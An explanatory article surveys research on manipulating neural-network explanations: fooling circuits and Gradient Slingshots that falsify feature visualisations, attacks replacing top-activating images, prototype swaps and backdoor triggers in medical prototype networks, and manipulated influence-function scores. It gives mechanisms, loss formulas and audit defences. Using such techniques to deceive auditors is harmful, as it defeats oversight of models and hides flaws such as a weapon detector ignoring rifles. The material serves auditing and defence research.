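How much people learn from the synthetic pictures is debatable. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page reports two large experiments in which the pictures conveyed no more information than simple baselines. They are still used, however, and not only for people to look at. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses them as a step in producing written explanations, so a false picture could make the explanation wrong.

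### A switch inside the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built the first networks whose synthetic pictures show whatever the owner wants. Their "fooling circuit" works much like the detector that deceives LIME and SHAP. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The owner adds a small classifier E that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualisation. A new neuron A then computes

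A = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) + max(0, D − kE)

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, the second term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0 and A equals D, so the search climbs towards a doughnut. The classifier has an easy job, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

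Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every output neuron of Inception-V1, a standard ImageNet classifier, and shuffled all the pictures. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the neurons' pictures show the Mona Lisa by adding a filter with that image written into its weights.

Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no classifier. It works because feature visualisation drives activations far higher than real images do. Suppose an added filter never exceeds 8 on any real image. If the owner subtracts 8 from its output and sets negative results to zero, the result is zero for every real image. A search that drives the filter to 50 still produces 42, so the search optimises for the added filter instead of the original neuron. They used this method to give all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

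Both methods require the network's owner to add parts to it before the auditor receives it. The owner doesn't need to change the auditor's software or know its random starting point. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that such an attack would often be plausible, and used it mainly to show that a network can process synthetic pictures and real images entirely differently.

### What a maximum can guarantee

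They then looked for the same split in an unmanipulated Inception-V1. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since they respond to colours and textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The test covered one network and one visualisation method, so other combinations may do better.

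Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose a user knows which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are, and wants to predict the activation for another image. If she always guesses the midpoint, she is never wrong by more than half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any neuron, there is another neuron with the same two pictures for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This holds even if the user knows that the function that computes the activation is a neural network trained in the normal way, or that it never decreases as the pixels get brighter.

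A neuron that sees only two pixels shows why. Let each pixel run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the activation be

f = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

For every w between 0 and 1, the highest activation is 1, when both pixels are white, and the lowest is 0, when both are black. A neuron with w = 0.99 depends almost entirely on the first pixel and one with w = 0.01 on the second, but their pictures are identical. If only the first pixel is white, one neuron gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, so the user cannot tell from the pictures whether an image will activate the neuron strongly or weakly. This problem arises even though the function is linear, which is about as simple as functions get. Full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input. A user who knows that the activation changes very slowly from image to image can at least tell whether it will be closer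 to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that synthetic pictures are usually misleading. The errors may occur on inputs that don't resemble anything real, and someone who sees a wheel in the picture may well be right that the neuron has something to do with wheels. Researchers studying their own network can reasonably accept the risk of being misled, but an auditor dealing with a dishonest owner has less reason to, because the owner can choose a network whose picture is misleading.

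### Gradient Slingshots

Feature visualisation requires access to the network's weights, so an auditor who uses it can also look for added parts. A fooling circuit would stand out in a standard design such as ResNet-50. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, therefore keep the design and change only the weights. The manipulator must be able to fine-tune the model on a sample of real images and know roughly where the auditor's search will start, which is easy to guess because standard software starts from noise centred on zero.

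Let q be the point the search has reached and q* the picture that the manipulator has chosen. At each step, the search moves q by ε times the gradient of the activation. The manipulator wants that gradient to point straight at the chosen picture:

gradient at q = γ(q* − q)

where γ sets its strength. The function with this gradient is

φ(q) = C − (γ/2)‖q* − q‖²

which is a smooth hill with its top at q*. On this hill, one step of the search gives

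new q = (1 − εγ)·q + εγ·q*

Each step therefore covers the same fraction, εγ, of the remaining distance. If εγ is 0.1, a search that starts at 0 and has a target of 10 moves to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and passes 9 on the 22nd step.

The hill has to exist only where the search will go. Bareeva and colleagues define a "slingshot zone" around the usual starting point, a "landing zone" around the chosen picture, and a "tunnel" made up of all the straight lines between the two. Inside the tunnel, the neuron should follow φ. Everywhere else, including on nearly all real photographs, it should behave as before. Fine-tuning approximates this by minimising

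α·L_P + (1 − α)·L_M

L_M is the average squared difference between the actual gradient and the target gradient at random points in the tunnel. L_P measures how much the activations of the manipulated neuron and the rest of its layer have changed on real images. The number α sets the balance between the two. For two transformer networks, the manipulator matches the height of the hill instead of its slope, which is much quicker. Manipulating one of them took about five minutes, compared with three hours for ResNet-50.

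Bareeva and colleagues prove that the search ends at the chosen picture if εγ is below 1 and the auditor uses plain gradient ascent. The proof doesn't cover most of their experiments, which use larger steps, capped gradients and, on the bigger networks, random rotations and crops, so the evidence for the attack is experimental.

The table shows results for output neurons, whose correct meaning is known. Similarity is how closely the synthetic picture matches the chosen one, as measured with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Identical images would score 1.

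| Network and data | Neuron and chosen picture | Accuracy before and after | Similarity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Zero, shown as a cross | 99.7%, 99.0% | 0.88, 0.93 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | Cat, shown as the word "fake" | 86.3%, 85.2% | 0.74, 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | Gondola, shown as a combine harvester | 71.9%, 71.4% | 0.64, 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Wolf spider, shown as a Dalmatian | 76.1%, 75.1% | 0.53, 0.69 |
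| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | Broccoli, shown as sea lions | 77.0%, 76.1% | 0.51, 0.50 |

No network lost more than about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The attack reproduced the chosen picture better on some networks than on others. The ResNet-50 picture had the Dalmatian's eyes and spotted fur and the green of its tennis ball, but not the composition of the photograph. On ViT-L/32, a transformer, the attack made the neuron's picture no more similar to the chosen one. The altered picture did match a description of sea lions better than one of broccoli, so the attack still hid what the neuron detects, which would be enough for an owner who wanted to conceal it.

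Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Across 16 versions of one design, the smallest lost 51 points of accuracy, while the widest and deepest version lost 2.3 points and reproduced the chosen picture much more closely. Manipulating ResNet-50 more strongly, by lowering α from 0.64 to 0.3, cut accuracy to 52% and made the picture slightly less similar to the Dalmatian.

A further experiment shows how an owner might hide a detector's flaw from an auditor. Bareeva and colleagues trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP, deliberately labelling every assault rifle as harmless. They then located a combination of neurons that responds to assault rifles. In the original detector, the synthetic picture for this combination shows a rifle, and an auditor could discover that the combination pushes the decision towards "no weapon". After the manipulation, the picture showed a penguin, and its similarity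 to the chosen penguin photograph had risen from 0.60 to 0.88. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%. The combination of neurons still separated rifles from other images perfectly.

The proposed defence is to look at the real images that activate the neuron most, which should survive the attack because L_P protects the network's behaviour on real images. For the rifle detector, 91 of the top 100 images stayed after the attack (an overlap of 0.84), and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. For the wolf spider neuron, 72 stayed (an overlap of 0.56), and the top image was of a Dalmatian. Even so, the images still pointed to the right concept in both cases.

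An auditor usually has only the manipulated network, so she can't calculate this overlap. She has to notice that the photographs show rifles while the synthetic picture shows a penguin, which she can do only if her collection contains photographs of rifles. She could also try starting the search outside the slingshot zone, for example from a photograph. Bareeva and colleagues don't test this, but a similar precaution, adding noise to the starting point, weakened the attack on counterfactual search.

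### Replacing the real images

A model's owner can also directly manipulate which real images most strongly activate a neuron. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned AlexNet so that different photographs produced the strongest activations. The attack requires access to the weights and the training images, and must take place before the auditor receives the model.

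In the "push-down" attack, the manipulator takes each neuron's ten top images and trains the network to respond to them as weakly as possible. In the "push-up" attack, the manipulator picks 100 decoys, in this case photographs of goldfish, and minimises the sum of

max(0, ‖f(x)‖² − ‖f(x′)‖²)

over all training images x and decoys x′. This sum reaches zero once every goldfish activates the neuron at least as strongly as every other image. In both attacks, a second term penalises changes to the network's outputs.

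Hiding one neuron is easy, since switching it off lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so Nanfack and colleagues attacked all the neurons in a layer at once. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than half a point. After the push-up attack, many neurons' top ten images included a few goldfish or were all goldfish. The rank correlation between the neurons' activations before and after was 0.65 on average, so two randomly chosen images kept their order about 83% of the time. This means the neurons had not simply become goldfish detectors. The researchers also found little sign that the original meanings had moved to other neurons.

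They used the same approach to disguise a bias. They chose 200 neurons related to people, some of which had top images showing mostly one gender. They then fine-tuned the network so that each neuron's activations had a similar average and average square for both genders. The top images became more balanced, but the network's decisions stayed about as unfair as before. The gap between the rates at which it recognised male and female baseball players fell only from 77 to 73 percentage points.

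The synthetic pictures hardly changed in the push-up and push-down attacks. One neuron's picture still suggested cats when most of its top photographs showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove synthetic pictures are more robust, since they had not tried to attack those pictures.

### Both kinds of picture at once

Three of the same researchers did so in a later paper. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, introduce ProxPulse, which again needs only the weights and training images. For each neuron and chosen photograph x*, it minimises the largest value of

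log(1 + C/‖f(x)‖²)

over all images x within a distance ρ of x*. The expression is large when the activation is small. The computer therefore looks for the nearby image that activates the neuron least, which it approximates with a single adversarial step, and fine-tunes the network to respond to that image more strongly. When this works, the whole neighbourhood of the chosen photograph activates the neuron strongly. Gradient ascent from noise tends to end up there, and real images change places in the ranking too.

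On AlexNet, ProxPulse replaced both kinds of picture for whole layers. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0% when it altered the fifth layer and to 55.7% when it altered the fourth. In the fifth layer, the rank correlation between activations before and after the change was 0.75, so the neurons mostly responded to images as they had before. The correlation was −0.28 in the fourth layer and −0.38 in a layer of ResNet-50. The neurons in those two layers now ranked images quite differently, so their new pictures may partly be accurate pictures of changed neurons. The fifth layer is therefore better evidence that an owner can change both kinds of explanation while largely preserving the neurons' behaviour.

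Bareeva and colleagues also tried ProxPulse on the wolf spider neuron of ResNet-50. It lowered the model's accuracy by 7 points and barely made the neuron's picture look more like a Dalmatian. However, Bareeva and colleagues developed a rival attack, and they tested ProxPulse on an output neuron, while its developers report results for hidden layers.

| Attack | What the manipulator must be able to do | Synthetic picture | Top real images |
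|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | Add neurons, and train a classifier to recognise visualisation inputs | Replaced | Kept |
| Silent filters | Add filters, and measure their activations on real images | Replaced | Kept |
| Push-down and push-up | Fine-tune the weights on training images | Mostly kept | Replaced |
| Gradient Slingshots | Fine-tune the weights on some real images, and guess where the search starts | Replaced | Mostly kept |
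| ProxPulse | Fine-tune the weights on training images | Replaced | Replaced |

### Are two kinds of picture enough?

An auditor who looks at both kinds of picture has a good chance of noticing any attack in the table except ProxPulse. In the tests, ProxPulse gave nearly all the neurons in a layer the same synthetic picture. This makes the pictures useless, but it would also make an auditor suspicious. A more dangerous attack would disguise a rifle neuron as a penguin neuron in both kinds of picture while its neighbours still looked normal. None of these papers demonstrates such an attack.

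The synthetic picture and the photographs can also mismatch without manipulation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the synthetic picture may show one of them and the photographs another. The unmanipulated Inception-V1 processed synthetic pictures and photographs differently through most of its layers. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would probably accuse many honest model owners.

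Agreement between the pictures isn't conclusive either, because both show only the strongest activations. The push-up attack changed the top of the ranking but left most of the rest in its original order. Sampling images from further down the ranking would make it harder to hide what a neuron does. Bareeva and colleagues found that looking at more of the top-ranked images often revealed the original concept after their own attack.

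Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to explore a network, not to confirm what it does, and always alongside other methods. They add that even combining them with real images may be unreliable, citing the goldfish attack. Testing the weapon detector on fifty labelled photographs of assault rifles would have exposed the fault from its decisions alone. But the auditor would first have had to think of testing assault rifles, and an unaltered picture of what a neuron detects could have given her the idea.

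### Looking at the connections too

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces most of one neuron's response. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky studied circuits found by pruning. The pruning method scores each filter in the earlier layers by multiplying each of its weights by the slope of the neuron's activation with respect to that weight, then averaging the absolute values of the products. It keeps the filters with the highest scores and removes the rest. People interpret the circuit by looking at a synthetic picture for each of its neurons.

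ProxPulse had little effect on these circuits. For one neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer, at least half of the most important neurons shown in each earlier layer stayed the same, and most of them kept their pictures. When the researchers pruned the circuit to 30% of its parameters, the neuron's original synthetic picture came back. The manipulation seems to depend on weights that contribute little to the neuron's normal function. An auditor could therefore look for manipulation by comparing the pictures before and after pruning, which requires only the manipulated network.

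The researchers then attacked the circuits with CircuitBreaker, a method that preserves the final neuron's picture but penalises the network whenever a previously important filter scores higher than a previously unimportant one. In the published version, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026), the correlation between the old and new scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6, while the neuron still worked much as before. The resulting circuits contained different neurons but looked about as plausible as the originals, so someone studying one would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

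CircuitBreaker doesn't show that an owner can defeat the pruning check. It keeps the final neuron's picture accurate but falsifies the account of how the network produces that neuron's response. ProxPulse falsifies the picture but leaves most of that account unchanged. An owner who wanted to hide the rifle neuron would have to do both, and the false picture would also have to survive pruning. Nanfack and colleagues mostly attacked one circuit at a time, and report that attacking several at once worked less well when the network had to stay accurate. Checking many circuits should therefore make deception harder, although an owner who knew which few the auditor would examine could target those.

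## Prototype networks whose examples do not match the input

A prototype network uses its examples to make decisions, whereas synthetic pictures and top-activating images of a network's neurons play no part in what it decides. The prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images, and it shows the user the same comparisons as the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model for most later networks of this kind, in *This Looks Like That*. They argue that an explanation made after training may misdescribe how a network decides, while ProtoPNet's comparisons are the decision process. Researchers call such networks interpretable by design.

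ProtoPNet decides by comparing lists of numbers that represent image patches, rather than the pictures themselves. Two patches can have similar numbers but look nothing alike, so its explanations can be manipulated.

### From patch to class

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network, which turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers that roughly describes one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length. For a dataset of 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per species. The network measures the distance d from each prototype to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score:

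log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, only the highest of the 49 scores counts.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, so that photographs have patches close to their own species' prototypes and far from those of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the numbers that represent the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the software can show the user each prototype as a piece of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts the weights that turn similarity scores into a total for each species. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others, and training pushes the negative weights towards zero.

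Chen and colleagues trace a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker through the network. One of the species' prototypes comes from the head of a woodpecker in a training photograph. It best matches the head in the new photograph, with a score of 6.499, or a squared distance of about 0.0015 if we ignore ε. A wing prototype matches the wing with a score of 4.392, or a squared distance of about 0.0125. With weights of 1, the two prototypes add 10.891 to the woodpecker's total, and the species' other prototypes add their own scores. The network calculates a total for every species and picks the highest, which here is the right one. The user sees a box around the bird's head beside the training patch it resembles, and the same for the wing.

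ProtoPNet classified 76–80% of cropped bird photographs correctly, depending on the image network inside it. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six networks.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final calculation is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two. Whether a prototype's picture shows people what the network is matching depends on the image network that produces the numbers, which is as opaque as any other.

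### Moving a match without changing the label

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked PrototypeDL, an older design whose prototypes represent whole images. They trained it with 15 prototypes on handwritten digits, then altered the digits so that the network's label stayed the same but the nearest prototypes changed. In one example, an image of a 2 was 0.23 from a prototype of a 2 before the attack. Afterward, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the two prototypes of a 2 were 1.12 and 1.29 away. The network still labelled the image a 2. The label can stay the same because it depends on a weighted sum of all 15 distances, while a user looks mainly at the smallest.

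PrototypeDL also gets a perfect score on a stability test that other researchers had proposed for self-explaining models. The test doesn't detect the attack because it covers only the weights applied to the distances. Those weights are constant in PrototypeDL, and the attack changes the distances instead.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, carried out a similar attack on ProtoPNet. They took a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then added noise to the photograph that made the prototype match a wrong place more strongly and the right place less. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see. In one case, a head prototype matched the altered bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head in the original photograph,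 and the network still predicted the right species.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by trying to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 correctly classified photographs per network. They counted the attack as a success if at least one match moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with the image network ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The rates for a single prototype would be lower, but a user who sees even one head matched to a stomach has reason to distrust the other matches.

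Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. That is a very large loss of accuracy for explanations that an attacker can still change about three times in ten. The training images had been attacked to cause wrong labels, not wrong matches, so training on images attacked to move the matches might give a better trade-off. Zheng and colleagues had suggested something like this, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not test it.

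Their second experiment involved no attacker. They saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. The compression is barely visible, but it reveals which half of the species a bird belongs to. The networks were 80–82% accurate when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% accurate when none were compressed. The explanations still matched wings to similar-looking wings and did not show that compression mattered. Compressing training photographs at random removed most of the problem. ResNet-18 then scored 76.3% on the original photographs and 74.7% on the partly compressed set. This remedy is easy to apply, but a developer has to know about the shortcut first.

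The boxes drawn on the photographs can also mislead. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, point out that a box is right only if each cell of the grid still describes the patch at the same position, which deep networks do not guarantee. They measured how often a prototype landed on the same body part in different photographs, and how often it stayed there when they added noise. They also modified ProtoPNet so that its deep layers keep more of the spatial layout of its early layers. Among the networks they tested, those that scored better on these measures also tended to be more accurate. Some of the instability may therefore be fixable without the losses that adversarial training caused.

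Another approach limits how much the image network can magnify a small change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) starts from a known guarantee for classifiers that pick the nearest prototype. If the numbers the network computes for an image are at distance 3 from the nearest correct prototype and 5 from the nearest wrong one, the label cannot change unless those numbers move by more than 1, half the difference. This guarantee does not extend to pixels, because a deep network can turn a tiny change in the image into a huge change in the numbers. But if the network never stretches distances more than tenfold, no change to the image smaller than 0.1 can alter the label. The same limit would also protect the explanation, since a change of 0.01 to the image could not alter any distance to a prototype by more than 0.1.

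Khan and colleagues train for this property by adding random noise to images and penalising the network when it enlarges the difference between the original and noisy versions too much. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of networks without the constraint to almost zero. They do not claim a certificate, because random noise tests only some of the directions in which an image can change. They also tested only the predicted labels, not the explanations.

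### Birds explained with cars

A model owner can also change the prototypes instead of the input. Baniecki and Biecek's earlier survey of attacks on explanations covered mostly methods applied after training. Their *Birds look like cars* (2025) examines networks that are supposed to be interpretable by design. The first target was ProtoViT, a newer prototype network that processes images with a transformer. Each of its prototypes consists of up to four small patches, and similarity scores range from −4 to 4.

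The attack exploits projection. The owner trains ProtoViT normally on the same 200 bird species, then runs 8,144 photographs of cars through the network and replaces each bird prototype with the car part whose numbers are closest to it. Finally, the owner retrains the last layer to correct for the swap. In a milder version, Baniecki and Biecek instead used 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 species outside the 200. The table shows accuracy on the bird test set, averaged over five runs.

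| Transformer inside ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The two larger networks lost only 1.5 to 2.5 points of accuracy when their prototypes came from cars. Projecting onto cars during ordinary training, without the search for close matches, gave much lower accuracies of 69–77%. In one of the resulting explanations, the network identifies a least auklet, a small seabird, largely because its eye resembles a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. In others, blue birds match blue car parts and black wings match black car doors.

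ProtoViT compares each image with 2,000 prototypes, and the scores probably keep most of the information the last layer needs, whether the prototypes came from birds or cars. The prototypes may work like landmarks, since a traveller who knows her distance from enough landmarks can work out where she is, whatever they look like.

These explanations are accurate in a narrow sense, because the altered network does compare birds with cars. The mismatch is too obvious to fool anyone for long, although Baniecki and Biecek warn that the swap could be hard to notice if users see only small patches. In a milder but more worrying version, an owner could replace prototypes that reveal an embarrassing shortcut, such as a patch of background, with plausible bird parts. An auditor who has the training photographs can check for this by running them through the network. If the projection was done honestly,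 every prototype coincides with a patch from one of those photographs, which substituted prototypes almost certainly would not.

### Backdoors in medical classifiers

Some prototype networks, such as PIP-Net, have no projection stage. PIP-Net learns its prototypes as patterns that are present or absent in an image and illustrates each one with the patches that match it best. Substitution therefore doesn't work on it, and Baniecki and Biecek gave it a backdoor instead. They trained it on two medical tasks, telling malignant from benign skin lesions in the ISIC 2019 photographs and abnormal from normal bones in the MURA X-rays. Hoffmann and colleagues had warned that false matches would be more dangerous in medicine, because people notice an absurd match on a bird far more easily than on a scan.

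The manipulator fine-tunes a copy of the trained network on each image twice, once unchanged and once with a small trigger pattern in a corner and the opposite label. In the "disguising" attack, a penalty keeps the copy's internal values for the triggered image close to the original network's values for the clean image, so the explanation hardly changes. The "red herring" attack drops this penalty, and the network can then show new evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Baniecki and Biecek placed four different triggers in random corners, which makes the task harder. The table shows averages over three runs.

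| Task and image network | Disguise: accuracy before, after | Disguise: decisions changed by trigger | Red herring: accuracy before, after | Red herring: decisions changed by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3%, 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3%, 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3%, 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0%, 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6%, 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6%, 87.6% | 97.3% |
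| Bones, ResNet-18 | 81.2%, 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2%, 74.8% | 77.9% |
| Bones, ResNet-50 | 82.2%, 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2%, 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Bones, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6%, 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6%, 82.2% | 95.8% |

ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three image networks, was the easiest to attack. With the red herring, it lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy, and the trigger changed at least 95% of its decisions.

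The success rates measure how often the network's decision changed, not how often the explanation hid the trigger. The evidence that the trigger was hidden is a selection of images and a measure of how far the network's internal numbers moved from those of the original network. With the disguise, this distance was on average 1.3 times as large for triggered images as for clean ones, compared with 26 times for the red herring. Some attacks failed, usually for one particular trigger or corner, and the explanation then highlighted the trigger. The paper includes no test with people, so it is unclear how often a doctor would see something wrong.

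Inspecting all the prototypes doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the images that illustrate them contain no triggers. Baniecki and Biecek also could not reproduce PIP-Net's supposed ability to abstain when an image is unlike its training data, which might have caught some triggered images. Their skin and bone networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

### Would named concepts be safer?

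Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for secure applications. Such a model first predicts features that people have named and labelled, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then predicts the class from those features. An owner cannot swap a beak for a headlight unnoticed, because each feature has a fixed name that people can check against the image. They also mention a possible defence called ProtoPDebug, which lets people correct a network's prototypes, but they test neither idea.

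They wrote that nobody had yet studied backdoors in concept bottleneck models, but *CAT* (2024) had already demonstrated some. Its attack plants a combination of concept values in the training data, and the model then predicts the class the attacker chose whenever that combination appears. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence called ConceptGuard. These backdoors are in a sense less deceptive than the ones in PIP-Net, because the explanation displays the named concepts that make up the trigger. A user would still have to recognise an odd combination among dozens or hundreds of concepts.

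*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) calculates the smallest change in concept scores that would change the predicted class, and proposes a training method to increase that distance. On 15 bird species with 312 concepts, the reported distance rises from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy falls by 2.2%. The second figure cannot be the true minimum, because each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores are at most about 17.7 apart. Replacing one bird's scores with those of a bird that the model assigns to another species would change the class without exceeding that limit. The training may well help, but the reported distance doesn't show how much.

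### A self-explaining classifier for security data

Prototype networks are also spreading beyond images. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XSEC, which detects threats such as malware and phishing websites from lists of measured features. Each prototype has a mask that selects a few features, and XSEC compares the selected features with the prototype using ProtoPNet's similarity formula. Its explanation adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes.

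On the phishing data, Shreekumar and colleagues compared XSEC with a ProtoPNet they had adapted to such lists. An iterative attack that could move each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation changed 15% of XSEC's predictions and 38% of ProtoPNet's. When it could move each feature three times as far, it changed 52% and 84%. A simpler one-step attack with this larger limit changed 47% of XSEC's predictions and 41% of ProtoPNet's. XSEC therefore seems harder to attack in most settings, but it was less accurate before the attacks, at 93.9% compared with 96.3%.

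That comparison concerns predictions. For attacks that keep the prediction and change the explanation, Shreekumar and colleagues compared XSEC only with LIME. XSEC's explanations before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.754, where 1 means that the features have the same relative importance, while LIME's had 0.131. Some of this advantage arises because XSEC uses the same masks for every input, so an attacker can only change which masks count and how much. This makes the explanations more stable, but not more faithful. Shreekumar and colleagues used a modified version of an existing attack, and they caution that their result does not establish robustness against adaptive attacks, which would be designed specifically for XSEC.

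### What the design guarantees

The last step of a network that is "interpretable by design" can always be inspected. Anyone with a ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights can recalculate the total for each species exactly, whereas LIME's linear model only approximates the decision. If the decision changes, at least one score must have changed. This is true even of the backdoored PIP-Net. Its trigger has to change some prototype's score, and the manipulator can only try to make that prototype look harmless.

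The design does not guarantee that a high score means what the pictures suggest. The examples of the head on the stomach, the JPEG files and the car headlights all depend on the step in which an ordinary deep network turns pixels into numbers. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototypes are useful for visualising what a network does but deserve no more trust than explanations of other networks. This seems right for someone who only looks at the pictures, but an auditor who can run the network can learn more, because she can test each explanation. For example, if the network is supposed to recognise a woodpecker by its head, covering the head should lower the score for the head prototype, but saving the photograph in another format should not.

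## Manipulated rankings of influential training examples

A prototype network compares its input with pieces of training photographs. Other methods, known as data attribution, explain a prediction by ranking the training examples by how much removing them and retraining the model would change it. Researchers use data attribution to find mislabelled examples and trace biases, and they have proposed using it to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data.

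### Scoring an example without retraining

Removing each example in turn and retraining would take a million training runs for a million examples. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect from the finished model instead. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on a test example:

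I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error, or loss, on an example. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss on z fastest. H contains the curvatures of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Apart from its sign, H⁻¹∇L(z) gives how far the weights would move if z counted for slightly more in training, and ∇L(z_test) converts that movement into a change in the test loss. A positive I means that z makes the test prediction worse. Removing z from the n training examples changes the test loss by about −I/n.

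Suppose a model predicts the same number for everyone, and training on 100 examples sets it to their average, 16. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the prediction minus the true value, and the curvature is 1. For a test example with a true value of 15, the gradient is 1. For a training example with a value of 50, it is −34. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−34) = 34, so removing this training example should lower the test loss by about 34/100 = 0.34. Retraining without the example actually lowers it by 0.28.

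Data Shapley applies the idea behind SHAP to training data. It scores each example by how much adding it to the training set improves the model, averaged over all the orders in which the examples could be added.

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Deep networks have many good sets and training often stops early, so the estimates can differ from the results of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. Different methods can also rank examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim, much as a bank can pick a way of scoring features that suits it.

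### Same data, different weights

When the price of data depends on its influence score, sellers gain from a higher score. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a dishonest party that trains the model, calculates the scores and may be colluding with a seller. This party changes only the model's weights, not the training data, the test data or the influence formula.

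For example, if the trainer of the one-number model sets the prediction to 14 instead of 16, the prediction still misses the test value of 15 by 1, so the test loss is the same. But the test gradient is now −1, and the influence of the training example with value 50 changes from 34 to −36. That example looked harmful before and now looks helpful.

Correctly computed scores have a regular structure because they follow a formula. Yadav and colleagues show that if the trainer reports false scores, an auditor who can supply test examples could detect violations of this structure with a modest number of queries. But scores from a manipulated model pass this check because they are correct for that model.

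To move a target example to the top, the attack looks for weights θ′ that minimise

−I(target) + average of I(z) over all examples z ranked above the target

while staying within a distance C of the honest weights. The first term raises the target's score and the second lowers the scores of its rivals. Since this search can get stuck, the attacker runs it from several starting points. Each step also requires the slope of an expression that contains H⁻¹, which is normally too expensive to calculate, and much of the paper is about doing it cheaply.

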